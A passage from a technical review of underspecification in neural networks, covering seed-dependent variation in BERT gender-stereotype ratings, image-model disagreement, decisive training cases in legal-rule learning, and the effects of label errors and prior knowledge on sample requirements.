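A simplicity bias should lead every network to make the same mistake, whereas underspecification predicts that networks with the same score on ordinary test data will differ, because chance decides which of the functions that fit the data each one learns. D'Amour and colleagues tested this by pretraining BERT five times and training each copy twenty times to judge how similar two sentences are, changing only the random seeds. The 100 networks had almost the same test scores, between 0.87 and 0.90. They then measured whether each network rated sentences about a profession, such as doctor or nurse, as closer to sentences about a man or a woman. The correlation between these ratings and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the networks and had little to do with the test score, so the gender stereotype was not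 necessary for accuracy.

They also compared pairs of image networks that differed only in their random seed. Two networks of an older type disagreed on 24.5% of ordinary pictures of certain objects and on 50.9% of photographs collected differently. For a larger type pretrained on far more pictures, the figures were 9.4% and 25.3%. Scale reduced the disagreement, but the networks still disagreed more on unfamiliar pictures than on familiar ones.

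Thus, if networks retrained with new seeds disagree on some kind of case, the labels did not determine the answer. Agreement is harder to interpret. Networks may agree because a correlation improves the ordinary score, or because training favours one of two features that fit the labels equally well. In Shah and colleagues' experiment, nothing in the labels favoured the digits over the vehicles, but the networks relied on the digits every time.

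Both patterns appear in the welfare benefit experiment. The networks trained on the small original set apparently all ignored distance, while those trained on the small tailored set varied widely. But Steging and colleagues generated new data for every run, so their results don't show how much of the variation came from the seed and how much from the sample.

*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) shows in simulations that variation between seeds raises the evidence needed to claim that one medical imaging model beats another. Even without including this variation, an earlier estimate had put the probability of a false claim above 5% in 86% of classification papers. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) formally describes the smallest test that can decide between two models that fit the data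 equally well. If two rules differ in one condition, a single decisive case is enough to decide between them.

### Which differences matter most

The presence of decisive cases is the explanation with the strongest experimental support. Tailoring the welfare data greatly improved the networks' rationale, with the same number of claims and the same training method. But the tailored set both added decisive claims, which have only one fault, and removed claims with several. The added claims provided evidence about individual conditions, while the removals took away an easy way to reduce the training error. Adding 200 decisive claims per condition to the original set would separate the two effects, but nobody has tried this.

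Comparisons between domains are weaker evidence. The fair trial networks did better than the benefit networks and probably had many more decisive cases. But the benefit claims also had many irrelevant inputs, and no experiment has separated the two effects.

The theory on random and systematic errors is conclusive within its assumptions. A moderate rate of random label errors only increases the amount of data needed, while a concentrated error can make the wrong rule the best fit however much data there is. There are fewer direct tests, and none of the studies replaced random errors with systematic ones at the same rate in a domain with a known rule. Wu's experiment with human preferences comes closest, since the harm from flipping the same share of labels depended heavily on which pairs were flipped. Missing outcomes belong with the systematic errors because doctors' or judges' decisions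 determine which outcomes are missing.

The networks probably succeeded at modular addition largely because the domain is regular. Power and colleagues' networks never learned the more complicated formula, which gives this explanation some support. But nobody has measured regularity and varied it on its own. The arithmetic experiments also differed from the legal ones in the number of possible answers, the share of cases covered, the length of training and the use of weight decay, and any of these could have contributed to the different results.

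Prior knowledge lowers the first bound by shortening the list of candidates. If an expert can narrow the 64 facts in the simplified benefit to 12 that might matter, the learner needs about 26,000 examples instead of 108,000 to exclude a rule that omits a condition as rarely decisive as distance. That is a fourfold reduction, compared with about 190-fold from making the decisive cases common. So an expert's time may be better spent finding or constructing decisive cases than pruning the inputs, at least when some conditions are rarely decisive. This comparison rests on the bound, not on an experiment with networks.

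Knowledge can also come from pretraining. Marty and colleagues suggest that a pretrained network already contains part of the description of complicated features, which lowers *K* and lets the network switch to them with fewer examples. This could be why reward models need relatively few preference pairs, but the theory's tests used networks with random starting weights. In the other experiments that built in knowledge, such as the single-step logic proofs and the simplified welfare benefit, the training examples also changed, so the effect of the knowledge alone is unknown.
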